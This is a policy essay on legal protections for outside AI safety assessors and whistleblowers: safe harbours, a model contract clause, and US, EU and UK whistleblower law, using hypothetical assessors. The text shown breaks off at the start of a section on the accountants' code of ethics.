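A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work done within agreed limits. The idea comes from computer security, where people who look for flaws in someone else's system risk being sued for breaking into it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommended in 2020 that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to take legal action against the researcher.

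In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed extending safe harbours to AI research. At the time, outside researchers often tested models through ordinary customer accounts, which a company could close if they tried to get round the model's safeguards. The proposal therefore combined a legal safe harbour against lawsuits with a technical one against account suspension. The technical safe harbour still matters to individual red-teamers. An embedded assessor is at greater risk of a lawsuit, because she may attack live systems inside the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest putting an explicit safe harbour into her employer's agreement with the company.

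Developers mainly worry that an assessor will treat the promise of protection as permission to test any system by any method. The agreement can therefore list the systems and methods it covers and the conduct that ends the protection. It should also protect an assessor who accidentally exceeds those limits, provided she stops and reports it promptly. Otherwise a careful assessor will stay well inside the limits and miss problems near them.

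Safe harbours suit testing because both sides can describe the tests in advance and the developer usually wants to know the results. They are much less useful for reports of misconduct, because nobody can list in advance what an assessor might discover, and the managers she reports may be the people who decide whether she acted in good faith. The version Charnock and colleagues describe covers findings reported "through the agreed process", but a whistleblower needs protection when that process has failed. An assessor who learns over lunch that a team has stopped running a biological safety test has not tested anything, so a promise about testing would not help her. The promise also protects only against legal action, not against loss of access.

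### Whistleblowing rights and retaliation

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that agreements preserve "any applicable whistleblowing rights". This is worth including because it reassures assessors that they keep the protection they already have, but it adds no new protection. If a whistleblower law covers only employees, outside assessors have no rights under it to preserve. The agreement therefore needs its own permission for assessors to report concerns. Developers will fear that this permission could become a cover for leaks. To address that fear, the agreement can require reasonable grounds and allow reports only to recipients who can act on them or advise the assessor.

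The published terms of real assessments include little about reporting concerns. SecureBio's practices do not mention whistleblowing, and none of the five headings it takes from AEF-1 covers the subject. METR's redaction statements cover only what may be published. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes at length from the September commitment, in which Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators would "report incidents", but the passage does not specify to whom.

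Developers address concern reporting in other documents, such as OpenAI's supplier code and Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. An assessment agreement could adopt the relevant policy in one sentence, as long as that sentence says the policy's protections cover outside assessors.

A promise not to retaliate should name the harms that a developer can do to an external assessor, such as refusing her a security clearance or cancelling a visit. The developer fears being unable to remove a careless assessor who has filed a complaint, so it should keep the right to remove her for poor work or a security breach, if it gives written reasons that someone outside the affected team can check. The assessing organisation has to make the same promise not to retaliate to its own staff.

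The agreement should also say what happens if the developer breaks its promise. A nonprofit that works without a fee may lose no money when a developer shuts it out, so a court might award it little. The nonprofit would benefit more from a right to finish the current assessment and to say publicly that the developer cut its access after a report.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

Assessors are freer to report bad news if their income doesn't depend on pleasing the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* restates METR's policy of taking no fee, though METR accepts tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms it works with for money to cover its costs. It discloses this funding and refuses any that depends on the results. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, which is a closer financial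 tie than either of these arrangements.

A developer that pays for an assessment wants to be sure of getting competent work. The agreement can fix the fee in advance and make payment depend on completing the agreed tasks, whatever the conclusions. It should set any allowance of free model use on the same terms, because a developer that can change the allowance at any time can cut it in response to a harsh draft.

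SE Gyges thinks such rules would not make METR independent. Gyges argues that tokens are the companies' main product, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them has in effect been paid. Gyges also argues that an accountant with METR's social ties to AI companies would have to stand aside. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that some of those employees work in its shared offices. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

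SE Gyges is right that free tokens have value and that disclosure does not remove a conflict. But Charnock and colleagues point out that excluding everyone with connections to the developers would leave few people able to do the work. They propose rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they have assessed. In addition, nobody with a close tie to the developer should decide whether the assessing organisation pursues a concern about misconduct, because an assessor may report a manager at the developer who is a friend of the assessor's own director.

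A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One offended company could then do less damage to an assessor's income. The fund would still depend on the industry as a whole, and any company could still refuse assessors access.

### A model clause

The following draft puts the protections for reporting concerns in one place. A lawyer would need to adapt it to the law that governs the agreement.

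> 1. An assessor may take any concern to her employer, her lawyer or the developer's board. If she reasonably believes that she has found a serious danger, a deception or mistreatment, she may also report it to a public authority with power over the matter. She may do either without permission or notice.
> 2. She may include confidential information that the recipient needs. She may include model weights or a working method of attack only if a public authority asks for them and can store them securely.
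> 3. She may report something she comes across outside the scope of the assessment, but she may not search outside that scope.
> 4. The developer and the assessing organisation will not sue, dismiss, remove or otherwise harm anyone for making such a report or for honestly helping an assessor.
> 5. If either of them cuts such a person's access or changes their work within a year of the report or help, it will give that person written reasons on request. The developer will do the same for the assessing organisation if it declines to renew this agreement within a year of a report.
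> 6. Assessors and the developer's staff may enforce this clause themselves. It overrides the rest of this agreement and continues after the agreement ends.

Suppose the board's safety committee has accepted a five-week delay with no precautions, and Ruth's employer has decided not to take the matter further. If her agreement contains only a safe harbour and a redaction clause, she was entitled to run the retest, but writing to an authority about it would break her confidentiality promise unless a law overrides that promise. Under the model clause, she can write to the EU AI Office the same day. She describes the weakness but withholds the method until officials ask for it. Her employer may think she is wrong to continue, but it has promised not to dismiss her for doing so.

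The clause also covers Daniel, who can ask in writing why his manager moved him. Ruth cannot ask on his behalf, so he can leave the matter alone if he prefers. The manager might give a false reason, but if it is in writing, investigators could later check it against the company's records.

The contract is simpler if assessors don't have to wait before reporting to the authority. Developers would probably object that Ruth could have gone to the authority on the day her retest failed, before anyone had seen the result, and they might ask for a waiting period. Three working days would have made little difference to her, since she chose to give the team that long anyway. But a waiting period would need exceptions for emergencies and for cases in which someone might use the time to destroy evidence, and the parties could argue about both. Without a waiting period, the authority can still ask the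 developer for its side, and a premature report to officials does far less harm than a premature publication.

The draft does not allow disclosure to journalists. Few developers would sign it if it did, and Ruth's employer can still publish within the redaction rules.

### What a contract cannot do

A contract binds only its parties. A developer's logs may contain a customer's confidential data, and the developer cannot waive the customer's rights by promising not to sue Ruth. The agreement also cannot stop a second developer from hearing that her nonprofit is troublesome and choosing a different evaluator.

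Ruth's employer signed the agreement, but she did not. People outside a contract generally cannot enforce it, so the draft expressly gives that right to assessors and the developer's staff. California lets a person enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit, but the rules differ elsewhere. The draft would not protect a data worker at one of the developer's suppliers who complained about her own working conditions, because neither party thought to include her. Ruth may also have signed a separate confidentiality form when she collected her laptop. The developer should amend that form to match the agreement, or she could breach one while complying with the other.

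Enforcing the contract is also expensive, because a small nonprofit would have to sue a far richer company that it relies on for its work. SE Gyges complains that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, and suggests that the company could have given a real auditor enforceable powers. A fixed term would partly address this, because the developer could not end the assessment early without breaking the agreement, though it could still leave when the term ended.

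The parties can make a refusal to renew less damaging by agreeing, for instance, on twelve months' notice, so that the assessor keeps its access while it publishes its last reports. The model clause would also entitle Ruth's employer to a letter of explanation. But if the developer writes that it has chosen an evaluator with different skills, the nonprofit may have no way to disprove this, and a court is unlikely to order the developer to invite it back.

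## Whom whistleblower law protects

A statute can restrain a developer that has made no contractual promise to Ruth. However, most whistleblower laws protect people only against their own employer, and Ruth's employer is the nonprofit. She therefore needs to know what each law prohibits the nonprofit and the developer from doing.

The answers below assume that the law in question applies where she works. "Probably" marks a reading that no court has confirmed.

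| Law | Protects her from the developer? | Protects her from her own employer? | What it lets people report | To whom | What a successful claimant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | No | A catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, certain colleagues | Court order, lawyers' fees |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No | Yes | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can act | Job back, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000 |
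| New York RAISE Act | No section on whistleblowers | No section on whistleblowers | – | – | – |
| New York Labor Law 740 | No, unless it hires her directly | Probably not | A breach of law or a danger to the public, by the employer | Supervisors, public bodies | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably not | No | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | State emergency agency, Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, certain colleagues | No right to sue under the Act |
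| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably | Probably | A breach of the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Full compensation and interim relief, under national law |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Only if she counts as its worker | Yes | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to anyone's health or safety | Employer, developer, listed regulators, sometimes others | Uncapped compensation |
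| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | No | Perhaps | A breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a danger | Regulators, Attorney General, Congress, people inside the company who can act | Job back, double lost pay, compensation |

### California

SB 53 protects a "covered employee". AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't specify the employer, and Ruth is employed to assess such risks, so a lawyer could argue that it covers her.

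The argument would probably fail. The statute requires a developer to tell all covered employees about their rights, by displaying a notice in its workplaces or writing to them each year, which makes most sense if they are its own staff. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who assess the risks, and an earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly used much the same words. SB 53 also has no such wording, and a court would probably treat the omission as deliberate.

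Daniel may well be a covered employee, since he works on the software that monitors the developer's agents. But SB 53 protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside assessors, so Daniel probably made no protected disclosure when he showed Ruth the logs. He would have made one if he had sent the same logs to his manager with a warning of catastrophic danger. Any employee whose job is to talk to evaluators faces the same problem.

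Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is older and covers employees in every industry. It forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting a suspected breach of law to a government agency, or to someone at work who has authority over her or the power to address the breach. A California appeals court held in 2013, in *McVeigh v. Recology*, that the lawbreaker can be someone other than the employer. If Ruth's nonprofit is in California, it could not lawfully dismiss her for telling the Attorney General that the developer had broken its safety framework, because SB 53 makes that a breach of state law. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees it does not cover to report breaches under section 1102.5.

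However, Section 1102.5 would not stop the developer from cancelling her access, and it would not protect a report about a danger that broke no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Whistleblower Network News's *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described protections against retaliation in the May 2025 version of the bill. None of the ten section headings now in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* concerns whistleblowers, so New Yorkers have to rely mainly on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

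The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (Section 740) defines employees fairly broadly, including former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors to further an employer's business. A freelance red-teamer paid by a developer would probably qualify. A 2021 reform removed the requirement that retaliation be a "personnel" action, according to the legal news service JD Supra, so suspending the red-teamer's account might count. The reform also extended the time limit for a claim to two years, according to the governor's statement on Vote Smart.

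Ruth lacks this protection because she does not perform paid work under the developer's control. Section 740 also does not clearly protect her from the nonprofit. The wording in Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York's Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) protects a report about "an activity, policy or practice of the employer", and her report is about another organisation.

Illinois's SB 315 creates a new group of outside assessors, but its whistleblower section does not mention them and protects only a "covered employee", in the same words as California's. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the yearly audits it requires begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditors to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted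 versions of published documents. But a developer can make them work on its premises, restrict their notes and copying, and bind them to confidentiality.

Even covered employees get little protection from the Illinois Act itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Act expressly rules out private lawsuits, whereas California lets covered employees sue over retaliation. The Attorney General can seek penalties for several kinds of breach, including failing to commission an audit, but not for retaliation. An employee punished by a developer would have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. That law concerns the practices of a person's own employer, so it would be of little use to an auditor.

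### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, and its examples include the self-employed, volunteers, and anyone working under the direction of a company's contractors or suppliers. The list is open-ended, so Ruth would probably qualify even though the developer pays her employer nothing.

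The directive also protects organisations connected through work with the person who reports, which would include the nonprofit. Its examples of retaliation include blacklisting and cancelling a contract for services early. A developer that ended its agreement with the nonprofit because of Ruth's report could therefore be breaking the law. The directive protects colleagues who risk retaliation at work and people who help someone make a report too, so Daniel might be able to rely on it.

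Despite this broad coverage, Ruth would be protected only if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose. A danger alone would not be enough. Each member state enforces the directive through its own law. If Ruth, the nonprofit and the developer are all in California, she can still write to the EU AI Office, but she would struggle to find a European court that could order either organisation to do anything.

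In the United Kingdom, the Employment Rights Act 1996 sets a much lower threshold for danger than the American laws do. A worker can report a danger to any individual's health or safety if she reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. If the problem is mainly another organisation's fault, she can report it to that organisation. Ruth's complaint to the developer would therefore count as a protected disclosure, and the nonprofit could not punish her for making it.

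Ruth could claim against the developer only if she counted as its worker. The Act's extended definition of a worker covers people supplied by one organisation to work for another, provided the organisations, rather than the worker, largely set the terms. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a junior doctor employed by a hospital trust might also bring a claim against the body that arranged his training. Ruth could point to her desk, her laptop and the developer's rules about how she works. The developer would answer that working in its offices does not make her its worker. Disputing this would be awkward for her, because the value of her assessment depends on her independence.

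### When reporting is part of the job

"Duty speech" is a report that someone makes in the ordinary course of her work. Employers sometimes argue that such a report is not whistleblowing because she was paid to make it. They also worry that, since an auditor may write dozens of critical findings a year, any later dispute about her performance could become a retaliation claim.

Under the US Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal employee whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing has to prove that her agency acted in reprisal for a disclosure she made as part of that job. Other federal employees can rely on an easier test of causation to prove retaliation.

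Ganz and Koch want legislators to protect duty speech without that extra scrutiny, since safety researchers and evaluators routinely raise concerns as part of their jobs. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 already protect employees' reports whether or not reporting was one of their duties. SB 53 doesn't address this, but it covers only people whose job is to deal with serious risks, so it would protect little if it excluded the reports they make as part of that job.

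Ruth's first written finding was duty speech, but her complaint to an authority would not be. Where the law is unclear, an assessor with a serious concern could describe the danger or suspected breach in a separate letter instead of only listing it among other findings. The letter would not guarantee protection, but the assessor's employer would find it harder to call the concern a routine comment.

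### Proving retaliation

Under SB 53, an employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the action taken against her, even if it was not the only or main reason. The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons if she had never reported. Section 1102.5 works the same way.

Suppose the nonprofit takes Ruth off its next visit three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General. Her director has emailed a colleague that the developer will be upset if Ruth goes back. Ruth has also missed two deadlines. The email is good evidence that her report contributed to the decision. The nonprofit would then have to produce strong evidence that it would have replaced her over the deadlines alone. It would probably lose if other assessors had missed deadlines and kept their places.

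Since 2024 California has presumed retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut the presumption. The EU directive goes further and sets no such time limit. Once a person shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, whoever harmed her must prove that it had proper reasons.

### What a claimant can win

Most remedies compensate for the loss of a job. They suit Ruth's claim against the nonprofit if it dismisses her, but would do little if a developer shut her out while the nonprofit kept paying her salary. Even an award of double back pay would then give her nothing, because she would have lost no pay. She would need a court to restore her access, or to award the nonprofit the cost of an assessment it could not finish.

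The injunctions available under California's SB 53 come closest to what an external assessor needs. A covered employee can ask a court to stop retaliation while the case is pending, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must also consider whether the developer's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. An assessment may last only three weeks, so an assessor could benefit more from a quick order than from damages awarded two years later.

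Daniel could lose much more money than Ruth. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in company equity. American courts have not settled whether whistleblowers can recover equity they had not fully earned when they were dismissed. According to Sayidali and colleagues, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity he already owned by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees on work visas who are dismissed may also lose their right to stay in the country.

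### Laws that override confidentiality agreements

Some laws stop a company from using a contract to prevent a protected report. SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the disclosures it protects. The UK's Employment Rights Act voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. The EU directive releases people from confidentiality duties if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

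Making a term unenforceable may not be enough, because the person who signed it may not know it is unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that sweeping agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this by making it illegal to impede someone from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, whether or not that person stays silent. One case brought under the rule in the 2024 financial year ended in an $18 million penalty.

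The SEC's rule protects "an individual", so Ruth does not have to be the developer's employee. The rule would help her only if the problem involved securities law, for instance if the developer had misled investors about a danger it knew of.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, another federal law, would help her in more cases, and it applies regardless of who employs her. Under the Act, an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law, is not liable under any trade-secret law. However, this immunity does not expressly cover a claim that she broke her contract, and it does not apply to reports of a danger that breaks no law. Her employer can negotiate permission to report in its agreement with the developer, which would cover both situations.

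### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with five co-sponsors from both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. The bill would use the "contributing factor" test and give a successful claimant her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including the cost of the case. She would generally have six years to file a claim. A developer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against her over a protected disclosure, or use an agreement signed in advance to force her claim into private arbitration.

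The bill has no fines for companies that retaliate. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want to protect public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Ganz and Koch, who co-wrote that proposal, advised against such protection in their general guide, published the same month.

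In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate versions of the bill in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. The amendment could take effect only if it was in a text that both chambers passed. By 5 December 2026 Congress had enacted neither the amendment nor the separate bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

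### The argument for a coverage gap

In their paper for AIWI and CARMA, Gitau and colleagues argue that the bill leaves out some of the people best placed to notice a safety failure. Their argument has four premises:

1. Outside evaluators are well placed to see the violations that the bill is meant to expose.
2. Many of them work for organisations that partner with a developer without a paid contract.
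3. The bill protects a developer's current and former employees and its independent contractors.
4. An evaluator who works for another organisation is none of these.

They conclude that the bill does not protect an evaluator from the developer whose conduct she wants to report.

There is good evidence that evaluators see serious problems, such as the gaps METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. The public record has more examples of technical weaknesses than of lawbreaking, but the bill also covers dangers a company fails to deal with.

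The argument doesn't depend on METR taking no fee. Anthropic pays Accenture, which makes Accenture a contractor, but the individual assessor is Accenture's employee and not a contractor herself, so the bill would leave her out just as it leaves out Ruth. The gap is therefore wider than the argument suggests, and would also include the people who carry out Illinois's compulsory audits. A freelance red-teamer whom the developer pays directly would be better protected than any of them.

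Sayidali and colleagues say the defence-bill version improved on the original by covering contractors, whereas Gitau and colleagues find that the original already covered them. The disagreement does not affect Ruth, who is not a contractor under either version.

The conclusion holds for the developer, but the bill might still protect Ruth from the nonprofit. As Gitau and colleagues describe it, the bill does not require the whistleblower's own employer to have committed the "AI violation", so a court could hold that it bars the nonprofit from dismissing Ruth for reporting the developer to Congress. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence, and few developers would have a reason to object.

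### Two precedents

Gitau and colleagues cite *Lawson v. FMR*, a 2014 US Supreme Court case. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed and advised the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were subject to the rules for public companies but had no employees. Lawson and Zang alleged that their employers had punished them for raising concerns about fraud related to the funds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a public company or its contractor to retaliate against "an employee". By six votes to three, the Court held that this term includes the contractor's own employees.

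Part of the Court's reasoning applies well to AI assessors. The majority said Congress was concerned about the outside accountants and lawyers who knew of Enron's fraud and feared for their careers if they spoke up. A law that excluded contractors' staff would have left many of them unprotected. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor warned that the majority's reading could let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who worked for a public company. The majority thought such cases unlikely and did not decide exactly how far the law's protection extends.

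*Lawson* is still a weaker precedent than it first appears, because it interpreted a statute that expressly bars contractors from retaliating and concerned a contractor's treatment of its own staff. It did not decide whether a public company may shut out an employee of its contractor. Applied to AI, the case would support a claim by Ruth against the nonprofit, but she may already have that protection.

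The other precedent is section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which protects employees of organisations with federal contracts or grants who report waste, breaches of law, or a substantial danger to public health or safety connected with that work. An agency that finds retaliation can order the contractor to reinstate the employee, so this law too mainly addresses retaliation by a person's own employer. It generally forbids the contractor to retaliate even at a government official's request. A similar rule for AI would stop the nonprofit from dropping Ruth to please the developer, but the developer could still cancel her visits itself.

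Gitau and colleagues argue from the history of Sarbanes-Oxley that narrow definitions can defeat a whistleblower law. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries. This history is a good reason to define coverage carefully at the start, but it doesn't show that a law should control whom a company admits to its offices.

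The EU directive is a better precedent for protection against the developer, because it covers people outside the company and counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. The US False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, is a partial precedent because it protects any "employee, contractor, or agent", but only against discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment.

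### A definition based on access

Gitau and colleagues propose covering any "person" (an individual or an organisation) that an employer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of an employer to include anyone who can influence the covered person's work for the developer through a written contract, paid or not. A covered person could take a claim directly to federal court if the Labor Department was the wrong place for it.

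The definition covers the main cases. It includes Ruth, because she has access under her employer's agreement, and the nonprofit itself. It also includes Accenture's staff, Illinois's auditors and a remote tester with early access to a model. None of them would need to show that the developer had paid them.

It would also include many people who are not assessors. A company may let thousands of customers try an unreleased model after they accept terms online, and American law generally treats an electronic agreement as a written one. A cloud supplier or a business partner with early access might qualify too. A developer that ended one of these contracts for ordinary commercial reasons soon after a complaint could face a retaliation claim.

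The definition would omit researchers who test public models on their own initiative, whom Sayidali and colleagues also want to protect. These researchers have no special access, so a safe harbour suits them better.

Ganz and Koch offer a narrower formula based on the person's work. It covers third parties that provide services for assessing, managing or addressing critical risk, and their employees. Combining the two formulas would work better than either alone. The law could cover a person who has non-public access, under a written agreement, in order to assess safety or compliance. This would exclude ordinary customers and most data workers but still include unpaid assessors.

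According to Gitau and colleagues, the bill protects someone who assists an official investigation or legal action connected with a disclosure, but not someone who helps another person make the disclosure. They propose protecting lawful help of that kind too. Their wording might still not cover Daniel, because he helped with an assessment before anybody thought of making a disclosure. The law therefore needs a separate provision to protect employees who honestly answer an authorised assessor's questions.

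### The case against wider coverage

Covering assessors would create some extra work for developers. If assessors received the same rights as covered employees under SB 53, developers would have to notify them of those rights, let them use an anonymous reporting system and send them monthly updates on their concerns. The extra work is small for companies that already run such systems for thousands of staff.

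A more serious objection is that developers could be held liable for not inviting an evaluator back, even though they often have ordinary reasons for that decision. Under the two-step test, an evaluator that lost its next assessment after making a report might need only modest evidence that the report contributed. The developer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have chosen someone else anyway. Some developers would renew a poor evaluator's agreement to avoid a lawsuit. An evaluator that expected to lose its place might also file a report to make itself harder to replace.

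The limits of protection could be unclear too. An assessor may see trade secrets, customers' data and legal advice unrelated to her task, and she may misunderstand what she sees. An employee usually knows the context better and has a career at the company to lose. But the reasonable-belief requirement also applies to assessors, and reports would go to authorities and people inside the company, not to the public.

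The most important objection is that developers might invite fewer assessors or show them less. Ruth can report a weakness only because the developer gave her access. A law that made developers regret giving access could leave the public knowing less than it does now. Developers could cut back without announcing it, for example by offering access to a model but not to internal messages.

Nobody has good evidence on how large this effect would be. Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators more access in the autumn of 2026, after EU protection for reports about the AI Act had begun, but the directive may matter little to work done in California. Illinois lawmakers amended SB 315 after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. The changes clarified who could carry out an audit and how to protect proprietary information. Those concerns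 were about audits, not whistleblowers, but they suggest that developers care a good deal about what outsiders can do with what they see. The objection is much weaker once access is compulsory, as it will be for Illinois's auditors from 2028, because a developer can no longer respond by refusing to admit any assessor.

Congress could avoid most of the harm by treating an existing assessment differently from a future one. While an agreed assessment is under way, a developer that removes an assessor or cuts her access after a report should have to meet the full two-step test. If the developer declines to renew the agreement, the evaluator should have to prove that the report was the reason. This would leave some retaliation unpunished, since a developer could wait for the agreement to expire. But it would also let developers invite a new evaluator without fearing that they could never replace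 it.

Under such a law, Ruth could send her retest results to the Attorney General, and the developer could not cancel her remaining visits because of it. The nonprofit could not take her off the project to please the developer. Daniel would have a claim if his manager had moved him for showing her the logs. The developer could still pick a different evaluator the following year.

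## Whether assessors should be obliged to report

Whistleblower laws and the model clause permit an assessor to report and may forbid others to punish her for it, but they do not require her to report. A duty to report is a legal or professional obligation to disclose certain findings, usually with a penalty for staying silent. For example, doctors in every American state must report suspected child abuse, and auditors of listed companies must report some illegal acts that the company has failed to correct.

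The difference between permission and duty matters when an assessor would rather not report. If Ruth is only permitted to report, she can weigh the danger against her employer's hopes of another agreement and decide not to, whereas a duty would make that decision a breach. Lawmakers would have to choose whether to bind Ruth, the nonprofit or both, and whether the report must go only to the developer's board or to a regulator as well. Requiring a nonprofit to write to a board is much easier to justify than fining an individual for not writing to a regulator.

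### The argument for a duty

The case for a duty has four premises:

1. External assessors learn of dangers that nobody outside the developer can see.
2. Assessors often leave a permission to report unused, because they or their employers depend on the developer for access.
3. A duty takes the decision, and so part of the blame, off the individual.
4. Somebody competent exists to receive the report.

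If all four are true, a duty to report would alert people who can act to a greater number of serious dangers, and assessors would suffer less for reporting.

There is good evidence that assessors see things outsiders cannot, such as the gaps METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. But they see only what the developer shows them, and a developer that fears being reported to government may show them less or not invite them at all. Staff might also say less. Charnock and colleagues already foresee employees moving sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot observe. A duty to report would make this worse, because Ruth could no longer promise Daniel that she would keep what he told her confidential. The employee who mentioned over lunch that his team had stopped a biological safety test would probably not have mentioned it under such a duty.

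A narrow duty to report would do less damage. It could apply only to grave dangers that the developer has not fixed after a written warning, and it could let the assessor withhold the names of staff who helped her. A developer that fixed its problems would then have little to fear. Compulsory assessments such as Illinois's would stop developers from withdrawing, but they could not make engineers speak candidly to assessors.

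The claim that assessors don't use their permission to report is harder to prove. METR's admission that concern about access affected its drafting does not show that it kept a danger quiet. Perhaps assessors rarely go to the authorities because developers usually fix the problems assessors find. A duty to report would also leave assessors just as dependent on developers as they are now. An assessor who fears losing access could obey the rule and still avoid reporting by concluding that the danger was not quite serious enough.

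Even so, she would have to record that conclusion, and somebody could check it later, whereas a decision not to use a permission usually leaves no record. A duty that applied to every assessor would also stop a developer from looking for a more discreet assessor. This is the best reason to prefer a general rule to a clause that each nonprofit has to negotiate for itself.

A duty would make some conversations easier. Ruth could tell her director that the nonprofit had no choice, and the developer would have known about the duty when it gave her access. But she could be punished for a misjudgement, so she might report anything that could look serious in hindsight. American financial institutions have a similar incentive to over-report, because they face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions but risk little by reporting too many. They filed about 4.6 million such reports in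 the 2023 financial year. The European AI Office's small evaluation unit could not cope with even a tiny fraction of that number.

The remedy is to punish only wilful silence and to require assessors to raise the problem with the developer first, which would filter out most false alarms. The law could also put the main duty on the assessing organisation. Ruth would then meet her own obligation by telling the nonprofit in writing, and its lawyers and technical staff would decide whether the finding met the threshold.

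The last premise is the weakest. A regulator that cannot judge a technical claim may ignore a real danger or act on an imaginary one. If it does nothing, the developer can say that the authorities looked into the matter and were satisfied. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours private auditors partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise. But a regulator need not settle the question alone if it has the power to demand the developer's answer and ask a second evaluator to repeat the test. The AI Office has these powers over models on the European market, but an American state attorney general may have nobody able to understand Ruth's test results.

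### How section 10A works

Financial auditors offer the best test of these arguments, because they too depend on the companies they examine. Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. The text in the U.S. Code takes a finding through four steps:

1. An auditor who comes across information about a possible illegal act must work out whether the act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the company's accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management as soon as practicable and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.
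2. The auditor must then report its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management has not taken "timely and appropriate" action, and the failure would justify a non-standard audit report or resignation.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and to give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. It may also resign, but it must still send the report.

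If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the SEC should know by the end of Wednesday. The company gets the first chance to tell the SEC, and an auditor cannot avoid the duty to report by resigning. Private parties cannot sue the audit firm over what it says in a report to the SEC. If the firm wilfully fails to send one, the SEC can fine the firm and anyone who caused the failure.

The one-day deadlines, however, start only after the auditor decides that the company's response is inadequate, and the statute sets no fixed time for that decision. An auditor that wants to keep a client can go on discussing the problem with management for months. These provisions also don't prevent the company from replacing an auditor that reports.

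### The accountants' code of ethics

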